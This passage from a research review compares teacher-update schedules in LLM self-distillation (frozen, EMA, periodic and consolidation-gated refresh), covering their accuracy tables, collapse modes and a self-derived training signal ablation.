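The last two rows are strong evidence that keeping the teacher fixed between updates can matter more than its age. Both teachers lag by the same amount, but the one that stays frozen for ten steps at a time gains 6.5 points. Wang and colleagues argue that small fluctuations in a continuously moving teacher reach the student at every token. Periodic refresh has a much smaller advantage, 1.06 points, over a completely frozen teacher.

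A fast EMA teacher didn't always do worse than the frozen teacher. Training on science with an EMA rate of 0.05 gave 72.26% on the science test, compared with 69.46% with the frozen teacher. The table leaves out the rate of 0.01, which did best among the EMA teachers in mathematics, so it can't show whether periodic refresh would beat a well-chosen moving average.

Wang and colleagues then trained one model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, its mathematics score rose to 56.42% in the first stage but fell back to 34.38% by the end of the last. Its tool-use score ended at 9.93%, down from 48.90% before training. With an EMA rate of 0.05, the model collapsed after the third stage and its scores stayed near zero. The reinforcement-learning method GRPO learned more slowly in the first two stages but finished above the starting model in every category.

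A frozen teacher therefore didn't protect abilities that the current training data no longer exercised. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported the opposite with an EMA teacher and demonstrations, where one model learned three skills in sequence while keeping the others. The tasks, contexts and training settings all differ, so neither result settles how much forgetting self-distillation causes. The negative result is a reason to retest refusals after any later round of training.

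### Twelve schedules on the same chemistry questions

Guo and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions, using the same kind of teacher as SDPO. They ran each of twelve schedules for up to 100 steps and tested the resulting models on 210 other questions. The mean ages follow from the formulas in the first section.

| Teacher | Mean age in steps | Accuracy at step 100 | Average entropy |
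|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 0 | Stopped at step 16 | about 1.05 |
| Refreshed every 2 steps | 0.5 | 22.5% | 0.90 |
| Every 3 | 1 | 67.3% | 1.72 |
| Every 4 | 1.5 | 65.6% | 1.54 |
| Every 5 | 2 | 65.3% | 2.00 |
| Every 8 | 3.5 | 59.6% | 1.41 |
| Every 10 | 4.5 | 66.9% | 0.55 |
| Every 20 | 9.5 | 62.9% | 0.60 |
| EMA, rate 0.1 | 9 | 64.5% | 1.42 |
| Every 50 | 24.5 | 75.5% | 0.50 |
| EMA, rate 0.04 | 24 | 71.3% | 0.73 |
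| Frozen | Grows throughout | 69.7% | 0.44 |

Guo and colleagues attribute stability to the frozen intervals between teacher refreshes rather than to the teacher's age. Their main evidence is a comparison of two schedules with a mean teacher age of about 24 steps, in which periodic refresh beat the EMA teacher by 4.2 points and kept entropy lower and steadier.

In the other matched pair, at a mean age of about 9 steps, periodic refresh again had much lower entropy, but its accuracy was 1.6 points below the EMA teacher's. The accuracy gaps in both pairs are small, at about nine of the 210 questions in the first pair and three in this one, and each schedule had only one run in this comparison.

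The winning schedule was also very close to a frozen teacher. The run lasted 100 steps with a refresh every 50, so only the refresh at step 50 could affect the final student, since the one at step 100 came too late. That single refresh led to about twelve more correct answers than no refresh, but the result doesn't show that repeated refreshes are stable.

### Three kinds of failure

Guo and colleagues distinguish three ways a schedule can fail. The first, reference collapse, happens when the teacher stays so close to the student that it no longer corrects anything. With a live teacher, answers passed 8,000 tokens by step 10. With a refresh every two steps, training looked normal for much longer, but the mean answer length then jumped from about 2,600 tokens at step 87 to 6,700 at step 88. The longest answers had begun to grow relative to the average about twelve steps earlier.

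The second failure is the gradual contamination of an EMA teacher. In a 300-step run at a rate of 0.04, entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0. Accuracy peaked at 79.8% and ended at 71.3%, so the model still worked but had lost much of its gain.

The third, state-oblivious collapse, comes from refreshing the teacher on a fixed schedule, regardless of the student's state. Each refresh copies the whole student, including any temporary disturbance. In the 300-step run with a refresh every 50 steps, the student's entropy was unusually high at step 150, when the trainer copied the student into the teacher. Accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero at step 189, with the model repeating itself. The model never recovered, because each later refresh copied the broken student again.

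The same schedule collapsed in all three chemistry runs, between steps 189 and 230, and in all three biology runs, between steps 120 and 170. The EMA teacher did not collapse in any of its six runs on these subjects. Neither schedule collapsed on physics or tool use.

A control run supports the explanation that late refreshes caused the collapse. Guo and colleagues took the teacher from step 100 of the periodic run and kept it frozen until step 300. The run ended at 76.5% without collapsing. Skipping only the refresh at step 150 would test whether that copy of the teacher caused the collapse.

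### Refreshing only after measured progress

The proposed remedy, Consolidation-Gated Teacher Refresh (CGTR), copies the student into the teacher only when three conditions hold:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
2. The average reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last refresh.
3. The longest recent answer is at most 3.2 times the average length.

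The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the second condition requires accuracy on the training questions to rise by more than five percentage points before each refresh. On chemistry, CGTR refreshed the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. The average reward at the third refresh was 0.844, so the next refresh required an average above 0.894. The student never reached that level, and the teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps while test accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%.

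| Teacher, 300 steps of chemistry | Refreshes | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen from the start | 0 | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 6 | 74.4% | 0% |
| EMA, rate 0.04 | Every step | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| CGTR | 3 | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| CGTR without the minimum interval | 12 | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| CGTR without the reward condition | 6 | 78.1% | 0% |
| CGTR without the length condition | 4 | 79.2% | 77.1% |

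The last three rows fit poorly with the idea that frozen intervals are the main source of stability. Removing the minimum interval quadrupled the number of refreshes and lowered performance by 7.5 points, but the model didn't collapse. Removing the reward condition did cause a collapse, even though refreshes were still at least 30 steps apart. In this experiment, checking the student before copying it mattered more than how long the teacher stayed frozen.

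CGTR also finished first on the other three tasks, beating the EMA teacher by 4.3 points on physics, 5.5 on tool use and about 1 on biology, where the test had only 50 questions. On physics it refreshed the teacher once in 300 steps. Guo and colleagues had already set all the thresholds using the short chemistry runs, which makes these results more convincing.

The reward condition compares answers with an external answer key. Safety training has no equally simple measure of progress. If the trainer counted only refusals of harmful requests, a student that was becoming too cautious would pass the check and then teach its caution to the next student. The score would also have to cover harmless requests, and preferably the quality of the answers, because a count of refusals would have missed the damage in the constitution experiment.

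### Frozen intervals against teacher age

The next table lists the schedules from all five studies. Scores are comparable only within a row. The scores for Yin and colleagues come from the best checkpoint, and those for Guo and colleagues come from the last step.

| Study | Task | Length of training | Continuous updating | Periodic refresh | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Skills from demonstrations | Typically 2 epochs | EMA best; live diverged | – | Stable but weaker |
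| Yin and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Up to 200 steps | Live 65.97%; rates 0.3 to 0.7, 64.51–65.35% | Every 10 to 30 steps, 60.00–63.47% | 41.04% |
| *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* | Varied mathematics | About 100 steps | Rate 0.05, worse than frozen | – | Less harmful, but below the starting model |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | One training stage | Rate 0.05, 65.34% | Every 10 steps, 72.94% | 71.88% |
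| Guo and colleagues | Chemistry | 100 steps | Rate 0.04, 71.3% | Every 50 steps, 75.5% | 69.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Chemistry | 300 steps | Rate 0.04, 71.3% | Every 50 steps, 0% | 72.5% |

Yin and colleagues' results are the clearest counterexample to the claim about frozen intervals. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the teacher's mean age rose, from 65.97% at age zero to 60.00% at 14.5 steps, and pausing the teacher had no visible benefit. Their live teacher ran for 200 steps on Qwen3-8B, while the one in Guo and colleagues' experiment failed within 16 steps on a model of the same size.

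Several differences could account for this. Yin and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at half the learning rate, so their student may have changed less per step, and a live teacher changes as fast as its student. They also used forward KL, while Guo and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When Yin and colleagues tried that divergence, their best score was 17.99%, below the untrained model's. Nobody has varied these settings and the schedule together.

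The choice of checkpoint explains some of the remaining disagreement. At its best, the EMA teacher in the 300-step chemistry run scored within about two questions of CGTR, and it fell further behind only when its score later declined. Shenfeld and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the best validation score, as did the privacy study in the previous section. A trainer who tests often and stops before the decline can benefit from an EMA teacher, even if longer training with it would do harm.

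The comparisons favour a narrower claim than Guo and colleagues make. Frozen intervals protect the target from step-to-step noise, and Wang and colleagues' age-matched test shows that this can matter a great deal when the moving average is fast. But the student can change a lot during a long interval, and an unchecked copy can then make the model collapse, which did not happen with a slow average. An EMA teacher, which has no frozen intervals, completed every 300-step run without collapsing.

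### When the student's own preferences become the signal

A student can influence its teacher even when the teacher's weights are frozen. In SDPO, the teacher's prompt includes successful attempts by the current student, so the student's habits can affect the teacher through its context. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) explicitly use the student's output this way in *Learning from the Self-future*. They train a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in any order, and show a frozen teacher parts of the student's own finished answer. They resample each answer until it is correct, up to eight attempts. Their method matched or beat most of the reinforcement-learning results they compared it with, but they report that it can collapse after reaching its best performance.

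An ablation in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) shows that a self-derived signal can fail badly without outside selection. The method compares the current student with its pretrained base, the version before any instruction training. If the student gives a token a higher probability than the base does, the method treats this as a learned preference. Training strengthens that preference only if a separate, larger model would also push the token in the same direction.

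The strength of each push is the log-ratio of the student's probability to the base's, minus the average of that log-ratio over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the base gives the first a probability of 10% and the student gives it 20%. The push towards the first token is then 0.65. If training raises the student's probability to 30%, the push grows to 0.94. The push gets stronger as the student moves further from the base, just as the exaggerated gap in the earlier one-number example kept growing with a moving teacher.

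Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 272 rounds and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 25.02% |
| Ordinary distillation from the outside model | 42.87% |
| Current student's preferences, filtered by the outside model | 52.64% |
| Starting student's preferences, filtered by the outside model | 34.47% |
| Current student's preferences, unfiltered | 0% |

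The model collapsed when it trained on a self-updating signal without an outside model to select which preferences to strengthen. It scored zero on all six sets, and all 10,560 of its answers were between 5 and 13 tokens long. With the outside model as a filter, the same signal gave the best result, and freezing the signal at the starting student lowered the score by 18 points.

The ablation differs from the other experiments because its training signal has no endpoint, whereas an ordinary self-teacher's distribution does. Its collapse is therefore closer to the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent than to slow drift in an EMA teacher. Fang and colleagues didn't test the starting student's preferences without a filter, the remaining combination, which would show how much of the collapse came from updating the signal and how much from the lack of a filter.
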